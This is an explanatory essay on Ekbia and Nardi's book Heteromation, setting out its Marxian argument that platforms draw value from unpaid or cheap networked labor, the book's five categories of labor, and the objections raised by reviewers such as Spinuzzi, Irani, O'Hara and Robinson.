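# Heteromation, by Hamid Ekbia and Bonnie Nardi: the book's argument, structure and critics

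## The book's thesis, origins and plan

*Heteromation, and Other Stories of Computing and Capitalism* (2017), by Hamid Ekbia and Bonnie Nardi, is about the economic value that companies draw from people who do things on computer networks for little or no pay. MIT Press published it in the series Acting with Technology. Ekbia and Nardi coined the word heteromation, by which they mean that someone draws economic value from "low-cost or free labor" through a computer network (p. xv, quoted in *Reading :: Heteromation*, Spinuzzi's 2020 review on his blog). People supply this labor when they write Yelp reviews, scan their own groceries, or take on microwork, small online tasks that pay by the piece, on sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Ekbia and Nardi hold that this amounts to a new way of accumulating capital, which means making capital grow by reinvesting profit.

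Both authors were professors of informatics when the book came out. Ekbia, at Indiana University, had written *Artificial Dreams* (2008), a critical and technical study of artificial intelligence. Nardi, an anthropologist of computing at the University of California, Irvine, was known for *My Life as a Night Elf Priest* (2010), an account of life among players of the online game World of Warcraft. She had also helped bring activity theory, which goes back to the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, into the study of computing. Its followers study how people act through tools shaped by a particular history and culture.

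### From automation to heteromation

Ekbia and Nardi introduced the idea in *Heteromation and its (dis)contents*, a 2014 paper in the online journal First Monday. They described a shift from automated systems, whose designers tried to exclude people at nearly every point, to systems that "push critical tasks to end users as indispensable mediators" and do little unless those users do their share. They argued that the newer systems bring back the people automation drove out, but without the usual arrangements for paying and rewarding them. The paper's cases were Mechanical Turk, social media and the video games Foldit, whose players solve puzzles about how proteins fold, and League of Legends, a team combat game.

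The word "heteromation" replaces the Greek *autos* ("self") in "automation" with *heteros* ("other"). In *From Form to Content*, Ekbia and Nardi (2018) use the term "automation" broadly, for any attempt to replace or reduce human labor by introducing artifacts, including the Jacquard loom as well as the computer. *Algorithmic Authority* (2022), an article about Bitcoin, describes heteromation as automation in reverse, with people doing tasks for computers. According to the article, a firm might want this because people are sometimes cheaper or easier to use than software. The firm may also have a strategic motive, since users who feel useful and involved may become loyal to the product.

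A third term, augmentation, means the use of computers to extend what a person can do. The 2014 account has two stages, but the book's first chapter has sections on automation, augmentation and heteromation, in that order. Augmentation and heteromation both keep a person in the loop. If one applies the book's definition, they differ in who benefits. A spreadsheet serves the accountant who uses it, while the writer of a Yelp review supplies something Yelp needs to have a business. Many activities do both, so the difference is one of degree.

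In *On the Margins of the Machine* (2015), a paper on robots, Ekbia, Nardi and Selma Šabanović, who studies how people interact with robots, outline a rough sequence by which a heteromated system comes about. Someone introduces an innovation with the promise that it will automate an activity and reduce human work, but technical limits prevent this. People then step in, as users, customers or cheap workers, to make up for what the machine cannot do, and nobody acknowledges or rewards their contribution. The sequence fits robots well but social media rather badly, since social media did not start with a failed promise to automate gossip among friends.

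The same paper distinguishes heteromation from what roboticists call mixed autonomy, in which a robot does some tasks alone and relies on a person for other, known ones, such as identifying an image. A heteromated system is never autonomous. One example is the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner whose owners have to clear the floor, put up barriers and free the machine when it gets stuck. The book repeats the example. O'Hara objects in *Pity the Poor Engineer* that people also tidy up before a human cleaner comes, and no one accuses the cleaner of exploiting the employer.

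This objection succeeds because the meaning of "heteromation" had changed. In 2014 and 2015, it meant that a system needs its users in order to work, which is easily true of the Roomba. By 2017, it meant that someone extracts economic value from the users' labor. For the Roomba to fit this later meaning, Ekbia and Nardi would have to show that the manufacturer earns something from the owner's tidying, for example because the machine would not sell if it had to cope with an untidy room. They could make such a case, but evidence that a system needs people does not establish that anyone profits from their unpaid work.

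### Three features and three questions

Ekbia and Nardi assign three features to heteromation: "an inclusionary logic, active engagement, and invisible control" (p. 39 of the book, quoted in Irani (2021), *What is digital labor and how does it change us?*).

Inclusion is the clearest difference between heteromation and automation. An owner who automates a factory wants fewer people in it, whereas a social network or a review site gains from every person who joins. Engagement means that the system depends on those people to post, rate, play, label or judge.

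Ordinary firms pay managers to schedule, train and discipline their workers. Ekbia and colleagues observe that under the invisible control of heteromated systems, participants do much of this themselves, through algorithms and help from their peers, which saves the company the cost. Their example is the Tribunal in League of Legends, where players reported others for bad behavior and judged them, and an algorithm then determined the punishment, all without a supervisor. They add that in games and on social media, the rewards can hide the fact that anyone is working.

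This last feature fits Mechanical Turk less well. People who do tasks there for money know that they are working, and they have every reason to notice the system that approves or rejects what they submit. But *Algorithmic Authority* says that the algorithm hides from requesters the mixture of humans and code that does the job. So "invisible" covers both work that the worker does not recognize as work and workers whom the buyer does not see. These situations probably call for different remedies, because telling people that they are working may be news to a player but not to a pieceworker.

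Ekbia and Nardi organize their inquiry around three questions, which Spinuzzi quotes from page 3. By what social and technological processes do companies extract economic value from digitally mediated labor? What is the nature of this value, such that capital can go on expanding as it must? And how do people come to take part? The answer to the third question is not obvious, because so much of the labor is unpaid. Broadly, the authors attribute participation to a mixture of social and emotional rewards, some pay and some coercion. The second question assumes that capital has to expand and that value from heteromated labor helps it to do so.

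### Technology as a response to capitalism

These questions rest on Ekbia and Nardi's view that digital technologies are "responses to the predicaments and opportunities of capitalism" (p. 7). On the next page they say that they regard technologies "largely" in this way. In the passage that Irani quotes from pages 8 and 9, the things technology responds to include economic systems, the division of labor, law and regulation, and government policy. Ekbia and Nardi reject the two descriptions that writers on computing tend to give, in which technology is either a neutral tool, good or bad according to its use, or a force that arrives from outside and changes society.

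Irani traces the view to activity theory, in which technologies grow out of a society's contradictions and then provoke new ones. She argues that if the tool view is wrong, kinder or cleverer design will not be enough to make technology serve people again, because the economic process that produced it continues. If the driver view is wrong, she adds, economists should stop treating technology as an outside input to which workers and institutions must adapt.

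O'Hara complains that Ekbia and Nardi treat capitalism as a single agent with a will of its own, one that always adapts and always for the worse. They concede on page 221 that "there is no such reified entity as 'capitalism'", but he reads this as a belated apology for having written as if there were. If any new technology can count as a response by capitalism, then no technology could count against their thesis. They support it by setting the history of computing beside the history of capitalism, but such a parallel can show that two things changed together without showing which caused the other to change. The qualifier "largely" allows a modest reading of the thesis, that one cannot explain why digital systems took the form they did without asking who paid for them and what those people needed. That is hard to dispute. The stronger reading, that heteromation exists because capitalism had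 a specific problem to solve, needs a separate argument, which Ekbia and Nardi offer in Marxian terms.

### Plan and evidence

The book has a prologue, twelve chapters in three parts and an epilogue. The prologue sets out the parallel history and the theoretical orientation, and Part I ("Looking Back") covers history and political economy. Chapter 1 retells the history of computing as a path to heteromation. In chapter 2, Ekbia and Nardi review eight existing accounts of how wealth accumulates, including innovation, Marx's extraction of surplus value, rational choice and the sharing economy, then add their own, heteromation. Chapter 3 follows capitalism from the Second World War to the 1970s and from 1980 to the present. Chapter 4 describes four predicaments of modern life (separation, precarity, futility and monotony) as background for explaining why people take part in heteromation.

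Part II covers five kinds of heteromated labor, with a chapter on each: communicative (chapter 5), cognitive (6), creative (7), emotional (8) and organizing (9). Ekbia and Nardi class social media posts as communicative labor, microwork and self-service as cognitive labor, and citizen science, in which volunteers collect or process scientific data, as organizing labor. Part III ("Looking Ahead") covers the mechanisms of participation (chapter 10); citizenship, deregulation and work (chapter 11); and utopias (chapter 12), where they weigh revolution against reform. The epilogue, on machines and people, consists of seven short "detours", one of them titled "To Automate or to Heteromate?"

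In *Automation and Heteromation*, a blog post from the same year as the book, Nardi and Ekbia say that their five categories rest on close reading of the literature and on their own ethnographic work, which involves watching and interviewing people as they go about their normal activities. Nardi had studied the League of Legends Tribunal with Yubo Kou, for instance, and had worked with other colleagues on what Mechanical Turk workers feel they get out of the job. For Brazilian banking kiosks, one of the cases of emotional labor, the authors relied on other people's fieldwork.

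Such evidence shows well what people do and why they say they do it, but it is much weaker on how much value changes hands, and the thesis is about value. Spinuzzi makes this point about self-service checkouts, where Ekbia and Nardi would need to separate out and examine the costs of the service but do not. The five chapters of Part II share fewer than seventy pages, so no case is treated at length, and Spinuzzi is not convinced that such different cases belong to one trend or all count as labor. Irani considers the range a strength because it brings in cases, such as the Brazilian kiosks, that scholars of digital labor had often ignored. O'Hara, who otherwise admires the book and its prose, finds its perspective almost exclusively American, which is a real limit for a thesis about capitalism in general.

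### Labor, value and the working day

Ekbia and Nardi take their idea of value from Karl Marx. On page 12 they describe labor as "a uniquely human capacity, which accounts for the production of economic value in capitalism". Under this labor theory of value, a commodity's economic value comes from the human labor normally needed to make it, so a slow carpenter's table is not worth more than a quick one's. Machines and materials pass the value of the labor that went into making them on to the product, but add no new value.

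Marx held that workers create all new value, and he explained profit by distinguishing labor from labor power. *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (Qin and Cheon, 2026) explains this distinction for computing researchers. Workers sell their labor power, the capacity to work for an agreed time. Its price, the wage, covers what it takes to keep the worker alive and able to come back. The employer gets the labor itself, and a day of it normally produces more value than the wage. The employer keeps the difference, which is called surplus value.

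Suppose a worker in a lamp factory adds $20 of value an hour, after the cost of parts and wear on the machines. In an eight-hour day she adds $160. Her wage for the day is $100, so the first five hours cover her pay and the other three, worth $60, are unpaid. She receives one wage for the whole day, so nobody can tell when the unpaid part begins, and the exchange looks fair. The employer can enlarge the unpaid part by lengthening the day. It also grows if food and housing become cheaper to produce and wages fall as a result.

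| | Hours worked | Value added | Wage | Paid hours | Unpaid hours | Surplus value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 8 | $160 | $100 | 5 | 3 | $60 |
| Longer day, same wage | 10 | $200 | $100 | 5 | 5 | $100 |
| Cheaper living costs, lower wage | 8 | $160 | $80 | 4 | 4 | $80 |
| No wage at all | 8 | $160 | $0 | 0 | 8 | $160 |

The case in the last row would be impossible in a factory, since the worker would starve or leave. Free heteromated labor seems to be such a case. It can exist because another employer, a family or the state covers the worker's cost of living. Nardi and Ekbia write that capitalism has found labor with "absolutely no obligations to laborers as human beings with basic needs".

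The analogy fits some people better than others. In Qin and Cheon's account of Marx, workers are exploited because they must produce a surplus for someone else to earn their living, not because their pay is low. That describes someone who depends on Mechanical Turk for the rent, and Nardi and Ekbia put typical earnings there at about $2 an hour. A person who posts holiday pictures sells no labor power and could stop without affecting her livelihood, so the description does not fit her. Ekbia and Nardi seem aware that the analogy is loose, since they say in their paper with Šabanović that their use of "labor" is only "roughly" based on Marx.

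In 2018 Ekbia and Nardi went further and wrote that the rise of heteromation "seems to verify" the labor theory of value. It is hard to see how, because economists who reject the theory, as most now do, can easily accept that Facebook makes money from what its users post. They would say that advertisers pay for attention. The theory does offer a reason why companies should need people at all. If only human labor adds new value, an owner who replaces workers with machines cuts into the source of profit. Marx described this difficulty as a tendency of the rate of profit to fall, and Ekbia and Nardi derive heteromation from it.

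## The Marxian argument for a new form of capital accumulation

Like Marx, Ekbia and Nardi start from competition between firms. Suppose a lamp maker buys a machine that halves the labor in each lamp. She can undercut her rivals and still earn more per lamp than they do, so they have to buy the machine too or close. Once they all have it, the price of lamps falls and her advantage disappears, but every firm now spends more on equipment per worker.

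The rate of profit is surplus value divided by total spending on equipment, materials and wages. Under the labor theory of value, mechanization lowers this rate because it increases spending without increasing labor, the source of the surplus. Each owner has a good reason to mechanize, but together they unintentionally lower the return for all of them. Reading Capital's *Chapter 13*, a commentary on the relevant part of *Capital*, explains that Marx called the fall a tendency because other causes can raise the rate for a time.

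In a passage on page 16 that Spinuzzi quotes, Ekbia and Nardi call it a paradox that rising productivity should reduce profitability, and they describe heteromation as "a capitalist innovation" for dealing with the resulting tension. The tension matters to them because they think capitalism must keep growing. In *The Political Economy of Computing* (2015), they cite the geographer David Harvey's estimate that it needs average growth of 3 percent a year, which would double an economy in about 24 years. Their example of the drive for growth is Mark Zuckerberg's 2013 plan to bring five billion people online.

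In their 2018 article, Ekbia and Nardi quote the philosopher George Caffentzis, who says that capitalists want both to get rid of demanding workers and to exploit as many workers as possible. These aims conflict in a factory but need not on a network, because users can do useful things for a company without joining its payroll. A firm that wants a thousand more clerks must recruit, train and pay them, whereas a review site can add a thousand reviewers at almost no extra cost.

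### An illustration with numbers

The figures below are an illustration and do not come from the book. They describe a whole economy over one year.

| Situation | Equipment and materials | Wages | Surplus value | Rate of profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before mechanization | 80 | 20 | 20 | 20 ÷ 100 = 20% |
| After mechanization | 180 | 20 | 20 | 20 ÷ 200 = 10% |
| Unpaid users create 10 of new value | 180 | 20 | 30 | 30 ÷ 200 = 15% |
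| Platforms take 10 of other firms' surplus | 180 | 20 | 20 | 20 ÷ 200 = 10% |

In the table, mechanization halves the rate of profit, and users' unpaid work restores half of the loss. The table leaves out the cost of running the platforms to keep the sums simple. If servers and staff cost another 20, the rate recovers only to 13.6%.

The last two situations are hard to tell apart because platforms earn 10 and pay their users no wages in both. But if the 10 comes out of other firms' surplus, the economy as a whole is no more profitable than before. The recovery to 15% therefore assumes that users' activity creates value, the assumption that critics dispute.

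The earlier step, from mechanization to a falling rate of profit, is also open to question. Machines make food and clothing cheaper, so wages may fall. If wages fell from 20 to 10 and workers still added 40 of value, the surplus would be 30 and the rate of profit nearly 16%, without any unpaid work by users. Marxists disagree about whether such effects can offset the fall indefinitely. Michael Heinrich holds that Marx did not prove his law and that nobody can. Kliman, Freeman and colleagues (2013) reply to him in *Unmaking of Marx's Capital*.

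However, lower wages can raise the rate of profit only up to a limit. Workers in the example add 40 in value, so the surplus could not exceed 40 even if they worked for nothing, and with 400 of equipment the rate could not exceed 10%. If unpaid users also create value, heteromation raises this limit, which a wage cut cannot do.

### A new law, and how it differs from dispossession

Ekbia and Nardi call heteromation "a new law of capitalist accumulation" on page 17. Irani quotes the milder phrase "logic of accumulation", and in 2018 Ekbia and Nardi wrote of a "new method". "Law" is a stronger claim than "method", because firms can choose whether to use a method, while competition forces a law, in Marx's sense, on them.

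The law, as Ekbia and Nardi state it on pages 24 and 25, covers both low-wage and unpaid labor, and includes pay and coercion alongside social and emotional rewards. The unpaid labor and the social and emotional rewards must be the main novelty, since employers have always extracted value from low-wage labor. Marx's account of the factory already applies to Mechanical Turk workers, but not to unpaid Yelp reviewers.

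One could justify the word "law" by arguing that firms that use free labor will undercut those that do not, until all of them have to use it. This is plausible for online reviews, where a site that paid every reviewer would struggle against one that paid none. It is less plausible for scientific research, where volunteers help on some projects but have not made paid scientists unnecessary.

Ekbia and Nardi also distinguish heteromation from accumulation by dispossession, Harvey's term for gaining wealth by taking over assets that others held or shared, as when a public water company is sold off. They write that heteromation lacks the "brutal, conspicuous mode of acquisition" of dispossession and comes in "on little cat feet" (p. 56, quoted by O'Hara), through small and scattered incentives that people barely notice. Heteromation also depends on including people, whereas dispossession tends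 to exclude them.

That contrast is mostly about manner, and dispossession can be quiet too. Robinson, in *With a Different Marx*, a 2015 essay on how companies such as Google and Facebook make money, points to the terms of service that users accept when they join a platform. Users may keep their copyright, but they have to grant the platform rights to whatever they post, so they can no longer control how it is used or insist on payment. Robinson calls this direct appropriation and relates it to the seizures of property that, according to Marx, began capitalism. *Theorising Digital Dispossession* likewise applies Harvey's concept to the data that companies gather from users.

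A better way to distinguish dispossession from heteromation is by what the company needs afterwards. The buyer of a water company has the pipes and no longer needs the former owners. Yelp needs people to keep writing because old reviews go out of date. Its reviewers also still have their opinions after posting them. So dispossession transfers an existing asset, while heteromation depends on a continuing supply of labor. Many platforms do both, since they keep old posts and attract new ones.

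### Whether users create value

Ekbia was familiar with the dispute over value well before the book came out. He, Jennifer Proffitt and Stephen McDowell edited a forum on user-generated content in the journal The Information Society and, according to Florida State University, also wrote its introduction. Their call for papers, preserved in Villanova University Library's *CFP* (2013), traces the debate to a 2010 article by the media theorist Christian Fuchs and a 2012 critique of it by Adam Arvidsson and Eleanor Colleoni. The forum appeared in 2015 and included Robinson's essay.

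Fuchs provides the argument Ekbia and Nardi need by building on Dallas Smythe, who argued in 1977 that commercial television produces audiences and sells them to advertisers. Fuchs says internet users are producers as well as an audience, because they write the posts that attract other people and everything they do leaves data that help advertisers find them. The platform sells the result and pays the users nothing. He concludes that users are productive workers in Marx's sense and that all the time they spend online produces value. *Economies of the Internet* credits him in particular with making it possible to argue that tweeting or uploading a home video is exploited labor.

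Ekbia and Nardi made a similar argument in 2018. They wrote that users identify themselves as targets for advertising, form communities that help to sell products, and produce content that companies turn into data and sell. They concluded from this that heteromation "seems to verify" the labor theory of value.

Robinson accepts the labor theory but reaches the opposite conclusion. He starts from the fact that advertising brought in 95% of Google's revenue and 85% of Facebook's in 2012. For Marx, value arises in production. Selling is necessary, but it only turns goods into money and adds nothing to their value. A manufacturer that pays for advertising therefore gives up part of the surplus from its own factory to sell faster. Google's income is a share of value that workers elsewhere have produced, which is the last situation in the table.

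Robinson also denies that users work for the platform. Marx did not count John Milton, who wrote *Paradise Lost* because it was in his nature and later sold it for £5, as a productive worker, but he did count the Leipzig hack who wrote books to his publisher's orders. The difference is who controls the work, and a platform cannot tell its users when to log on, how long to stay or what to write. Robinson says that tracking software produces the data while people are busy with something else.

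Ekbia and Nardi could reply that their "invisible control" is still control. Robinson himself says that platforms decide what their software allows and can punish individual users. But deciding what people can do on a site gives a platform much less control than commanding their working hours, and it isn't enough to make them workers. The owner of a shopping mall also decides what shoppers can do there, but doesn't employ them. Microwork is a stronger case for Ekbia and Nardi, since the buyer specifies the task and can reject the result.

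Robinson also raises a problem of measurement. If users' time creates the value that platforms sell, revenue should depend on that time, but an hour online by someone about to buy a car is worth far more to advertisers than an hour by someone with no money to spend. Arvidsson and Colleoni also criticize Fuchs for failing to find a convincing measure. They argue that the value comes instead from users' emotional attachment to brands and companies, which financial markets turn into share prices. Robinson replies that people have loved many brands that went out of business.

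The difference in price does not by itself refute Fuchs, because Marx did not expect each good to sell at its value. In a passage quoted in *The tendency for the rate of profit to decline*, from New Politics, he describes how capital leaves low-profit industries for high-profit ones until average profits are equal and prices have moved away from values. Fuchs could say the same of advertising, but it would then be very hard to use platform revenue as evidence that users create value, since almost any revenue would fit the claim.

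Other Marxists describe platform income as rent, meaning income from controlling access to something. Sadowski, in *The Internet of Landlords*, extends the theory of rent from land to platforms and data, and treats platforms as a dominant kind of rentier. Unlike the user-labor account, this explains why MySpace could collapse despite having millions of unpaid users. Unpaid labor is not enough to make a platform profitable. The platform must also be hard for users and advertisers to leave, and Robinson describes how Google tries to achieve this by tying its services together.

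The rent view also has Marxist opponents. *Digital Information and Value* disputes Jakob Rigi's thesis that profits from selling digital information are rent, and questions his premise that such information has no value.

Whether platforms collect rent or a fee for helping firms to sell makes little difference to Ekbia and Nardi's argument. In either case heteromation can make Google rich, but it does not add to the total surplus. Robinson's account allows for one exception, in which faster sales let a manufacturer recover and reuse its money sooner. In the mechanized economy above, if better advertising shortened the cycle from twelve months to ten, the same 200 would yield 24 a year instead of 20, and the rate of profit would rise from 10% to 12%. The extra surplus would still come from the factory workers, not from the users.

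Economists who reject the labor theory of value can treat the use of online services as a trade, in which people look at advertisements in return for search, email and video hosting. Spinuzzi makes a similar argument about self-checkout, where customers may knowingly accept the work in exchange for lower prices. O'Hara goes further and complains that the book never considers whether most people, fully aware of what they are doing, prefer life under capitalism to the alternatives.

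But a trade that suits both sides can harm someone else. In their 2015 article, Ekbia and Nardi observe that free contributions displace work people used to be paid for, and that this has reduced the value of creative workers' work. A user who enjoys reviewing films for free may help put a paid critic out of work. The terms may also be poor. Nardi and Ekbia complain that Yelp puts the reviews it prefers first unless the user changes the setting on every visit, and they ask whether people whose labor supports a company should share in running it. One can accept both points without accepting the labor theory of value, but neither is evidence that heteromation raises the rate of profit.

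Ekbia and Nardi do not seem to have answered the rent argument directly. In *Keynes's Grandchildren and Marx's Gig Workers* (2019), they draw attention to "hidden forms of value creation" in the current economy, which restates the claim that Robinson disputes. Robinson seems to be right about advertising on Marx's own terms. Microwork probably does create surplus value, but through the old mechanism.

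### Whether this is a new phase

The other dispute is about whether heteromation is new. In *Social Inequality and HCI*, a paper for human-computer interaction researchers, Ekbia and Nardi say that capitalism has reinvented itself several times in the last century or so and that computing has changed along with it. Heteromation would be the latest such change, and Blunden (2017), in a favorable review, calls it a "new stage of capitalist exploitation". Fuchs and Fisher are more cautious in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a collection on value and labor. They say that digitization has changed how companies extract value from labor, but not the capitalist nature of society.

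Irani considers heteromation an example of a wider phenomenon. She compares it with what the anthropologist Anna Tsing calls "salvage accumulation", in which a business makes money from things it neither produces nor maintains. Tsing studied the trade in matsutake, a mushroom that sells for high prices in Japan. Hobbyists and small traders pick the mushrooms in burnt forests, partly for money and partly because they love the forest. Brokers sort them, and merchants package them for expensive shops. The merchants profit from forest fires and the pickers' free time without having to build a factory or fence off the land.

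The resemblance is close, because a platform also profits from things people do for their own reasons, such as keeping up with friends or showing off a skill, and does little to sustain the friendships or teach the skills. Irani means the comparison as praise for the book's reach. But if mushroom merchants accumulate capital in the same way, computer networks have extended an existing practice, and the phrase "new law" is too strong.

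There are older examples within computing and the media. Irani cites Lisa Nakamura's work on the Navajo women who made early electronics, which shows that technology companies profited from people's cultural capacities decades before social media. The theory of free online labor is not new either. According to Xia's *Rethinking digital labour* (2021), Tiziana Terranova wrote in 2004 that people who built websites and took part in mailing lists without pay were both enjoying themselves and being exploited.

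Smythe's television audience is a harder case for Ekbia and Nardi. If looking at advertisements creates value, as Fuchs's argument implies, then viewers were already creating it in the 1950s and the practice is not new. Ekbia and Nardi can answer that television viewers only watched, while heteromation requires active engagement. But then they have to argue that the value comes from what users make and do, even though most of the money comes from advertisers who pay to reach those users.

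Goodwin, in *Mission Impossible?*, raises a related objection to Kylie Jarrett's book *Digital Labor*, which also groups social media users with paid platform workers. He argues that almost everything she attributes to digital labor also occurs elsewhere. Interns work unpaid in many industries, university staff work long hours of unpaid overtime, and hospitality workers face discipline through customer ratings. He also objects that the book lacks figures on the size of each kind of digital labor. Ekbia and Nardi have the same problem. A large enough change of degree can amount to a new phase, but they would have to measure it, and their evidence consists mainly of cases.

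Shoshana Zuboff argues instead that what is new is surveillance capitalism, in which companies profit by tracking and steering people's behavior. Irani notes that the two theories cover some of the same technologies, such as targeted advertising and Fitbit fitness trackers, but she finds *Heteromation* broader because it goes beyond the harm to individual freedom and covers many more ways of extracting value. In their 2018 article, Ekbia and Nardi describe a cycle close to Zuboff's, in which companies monitor people, mine the data for patterns, mark people as belonging to categories, and manipulate them.

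Some cases fit only one of the two theories. A phone that records its owner's location while she sleeps collects data without any labor on her part, so only Zuboff's theory covers it. A volunteer who sorts galaxy photographs for astronomers does unpaid work, which fits heteromation, but nobody needs to track her. The remedies also differ, since paying users would not end surveillance and Yelp's reviewers would still be unpaid if tracking were banned. Many companies rely on both practices, so it is hard to see why either should define the whole period.

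O'Hara's charge that Ekbia and Nardi treat capitalism as a single agent, despite what they concede on page 221, is also relevant here. On page 187, for example, they write that capitalist projects exist "so that the rich can discover how much richer they can get". O'Hara asks whether some capitalists might sincerely believe they are helping people. He also objects that Ekbia and Nardi do not distinguish between technology companies as different as Alphabet, Tencent and Safaricom, or ask whether these companies' priorities differ from those of an oil company.

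One can restate the argument without assuming that a single agent plans the change. Some managers, who need not know or care about the general rate of profit, find that users will do useful work without pay. Their firms do well, investors move money toward those firms, and others copy them. Marx explained mechanization in the same way. But this version weakens the link to falling profits, because managers would welcome unpaid labor just as much while profits were rising. To show that heteromation is a response to the falling rate of profit, Ekbia and Nardi would need evidence about timing, for instance that companies turned to unpaid users when and where their returns on ordinary investment had declined.

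## The five kinds of labor and why people take part

Most of the evidence for heteromation is in Part II of the book, where Ekbia and Nardi sort their cases by what people contribute. The boundaries between the categories are loose. Nardi calls a similar set "rough" in an earlier essay, *Inequality and Limits*, which counted game modifications as cognitive labor and self-service as a separate kind. The book moves game modifications to creative labor and self-service to cognitive labor.

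### Communicative labor

Anyone who posts on social media supplies communicative labor that benefits the platform's owner. Companies sell users' data and use it to target advertisements and, as Nardi points out, to design new products. A lively discussion under a news story brings more clicks and keeps readers on the page, so the site's owner can charge more for advertising. In return, users get contact with other people and what Ekbia and colleagues call "micro-validation", meaning likes, follows and endorsements.

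Many other scholars had studied livestream performers, but according to Irani, Ekbia and Nardi argue on page 106 of the book that the audience works too. They describe how viewers' various motives end up producing value for someone else. The argument is plausible for viewers who fill the chat with jokes and questions, since they are part of the show. But a viewer who only watches is no more actively engaged than Smythe's television audience.

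### Cognitive labor

Businesses and researchers on Amazon Mechanical Turk pay workers a few cents for each task. In 2017, Nardi and Ekbia put earnings there at about $2 an hour, when the US federal minimum wage was $7.25. They reject some economists' view that this is extra income, because many of the workers need it for basic living expenses. The workers have no benefits or job protections. Nardi reports that even these workers mention motives other than money, which may help explain why they choose this work.

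At a self-checkout, the shopper does the cashier's job. Ekbia and Nardi argue that the machine moves the mental work from the cashier to the shopper, whose labor "costs capital little or nothing" (p. 108, quoted by Spinuzzi). They consider "self-service" a contradiction in terms, since the store provides "no service at all" (p. 111).

Spinuzzi objects that this reasoning treats checkout as part of what the shopper pays for, so the store seems to trick her into doing the work while it keeps the money. In his view, stores used to include the cost of a cashier in their prices because otherwise people would walk out without paying or pay the wrong amount. Self-checkout machines let stores separate the service from the goods, and some shoppers are willing to scan their own items, which lowers costs in a business with very thin profit margins. He compares these shoppers to drivers who pump their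 own gas because it is cheaper, and to people who cook at home when they could eat in a restaurant.

Some shoppers may even prefer the machine. Writing in April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Spinuzzi noted that what had been an imposition in January was now an additional service, because it kept him away from other people. He thought he might pay more for it. He grants that stores may still be charging for a service they no longer provide, but we could only tell by examining the costs, which Ekbia and Nardi do not do.

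Nobody can tell whether self-checkout extracts anything from shoppers without knowing how much of the savings stores pass on to them. Suppose a cashier costs $20 an hour and serves 40 customers in that time, or 50 cents per customer, while the machines and their attendant cost 20 cents per customer. If the store lowers its prices by the whole 30 cents, a shopper who spends two minutes scanning earns the equivalent of $9 an hour. If the store keeps the 30 cents, she works for nothing, although she would have spent some of that time at the cashier's till anyway. Competition between stores pushes them to pass the savings on.

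### Creative labor

In *Why I Haven't Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Bomb*, a talk to anthropologists, Nardi (2017) describes how much World of Warcraft players do for the game. They recruit and train newcomers, establish norms of behavior, write guides, make videos and stream their games. Their enthusiasm keeps other people playing, which matters to the producer, Blizzard Entertainment, because players pay by subscription. Nardi puts the company's annual revenue at $5 billion and its staff at 5,000, or $1 million per employee. But an extra copy of software costs almost nothing to make, so revenue per employee can be high whether or not customers help.

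Some players, known as modders, write add-ons that improve the game, and others download them for free. Nardi says that game companies incorporate such modifications into their own products. In her talk she quotes the media scholar Julian Kücklich, who argues that developers would struggle to find new ideas without modders, and that the modding community gives them a huge "test-market". A section heading in chapter 7 lists the rewards as "Identity, Community, and Labors of Love". Modding is probably Ekbia and Nardi's best example of unpaid labor, because an add-on is a finished product that the company might otherwise have paid programmers to write, so one could estimate how much money it saved.

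Other people make videos for YouTube, write fan fiction or contribute political essays to sites such as Daily Kos. The sites get material that attracts visitors, and the contributors get an audience. Chapter 7 also covers logo design. Unlike most modders, designers who enter online logo contests hope to earn money, but a typical contest draws many entries and the client pays only for the winning one.

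### Emotional labor

MIT Press describes emotional labor as "often hidden within paid jobs", in a summary included in P2P Foundation's *Heteromation as the New Division of Labor Between Machines and Humans*. One example is the work caregivers do with Paro, a furry robot shaped like a baby seal and designed for people with dementia. Its inventor, Takanori Shibata, wrote that it "acts autonomously". Several studies found that it improved patients' moods and reduced their stress.

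Ekbia and colleagues discuss a study in which Chang, Šabanović and Huber watched people use Paro, a robotic seal, in an American nursing home. Residents often did not notice the seal, hesitated to touch it, or paid more attention to the television. Most successful encounters began with encouragement from staff or family. In an earlier study, the same researchers described a therapist who asked residents questions, showed them how to interact with the seal and pointed out others who were doing so.

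Ekbia and colleagues say that nursing home owners profit from this kind of labor, and that Shibata presumably does too. The caregivers receive wages but nothing extra. However, Irani reports, citing page 139, that they use the robot to take a break from interacting with residents. Whether Paro adds to their unpaid work therefore depends on whether it takes more effort than it saves. The work has also received some acknowledgment, since Shibata helped develop training and certification for caregivers.

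In Brazil, "self-service" kiosks in shops and offices give people who live far from cities access to banking and state services. Irani recounts from the book that customers rely on shop owners and internet café workers to operate the kiosks. These helpers translate customers' requests into steps on the machine, make repairs, and often give advice about other parts of life (p. 140). They get no share of what the bank gains (p. 141). They say they help out of civic feeling and because they value their relationships with others. This is a clearer case than Paro because the helpers do not work for the bank, which would otherwise need its own staff. A kiosk may bring a shop more customers, though, so it is hard to say how much the helpers lose.

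The same chapter includes owners who tidy up for a Roomba. Clearing a floor takes little emotional effort, and the example seems to be included only because the Roomba, like Paro, is a robot. The owner gets a clean floor from a machine she bought, and if the preparation is too much trouble, she can sweep instead. O'Hara's comparison with a human cleaner works here but would not for the kiosk helpers, because they look after someone else's customers.

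### Organizing labor

The chapter on organizing labor covers customer reviews and citizen science. Ekbia and Nardi title the section on reviews "Transferring the Cost of Control". A hotel chain, for instance, can pay inspectors to find out which of its hotels are dirty, or it can read what guests write on Tripadvisor. The reviews save the chain money and bring in revenue for Tripadvisor, while guests get a chance to complain and can use other people's reviews.

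In citizen science, researchers get data they might not be able to afford otherwise. Irani writes that Ekbia and Nardi show how the designers of these projects decide which of a project's goals participants see, to attract people who want to learn or to meet others. Ekbia and Nardi write that designers "give the impression that participants volunteer and are not working for free" (p. 151). But the participants do volunteer, just as people do at a food bank, and a university that publishes its results for everyone is not accumulating capital. Nardi hopes that heteromated labor will shift from producing data for advertisers to activities such as citizen science, which she thinks enrich culture. If she is right, citizen science looks more like an alternative to heteromation than an example of it.

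### Why people take part

Chapter 10 describes the mix of social and emotional rewards, pay and coercion that leads people to take part. Likes on social media are a social reward, and the satisfaction of helping a neighbor use a banking kiosk is an emotional one. Mechanical Turk and Uber offer small payments. Uber drivers supply their own cars and, as Ekbia and Nardi point out, bear all the risk. The book's examples of coercion are self-service and "gatekeeper apps" such as Academia.edu, a site for sharing academic papers.

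The division between payment and coercion doesn't reflect how much pressure people are under. Having to join a website to read a paper is classed as coercion, though it is only a nuisance. A Mechanical Turk worker who needs the money for food is under much more pressure, but her work is classed under payment.

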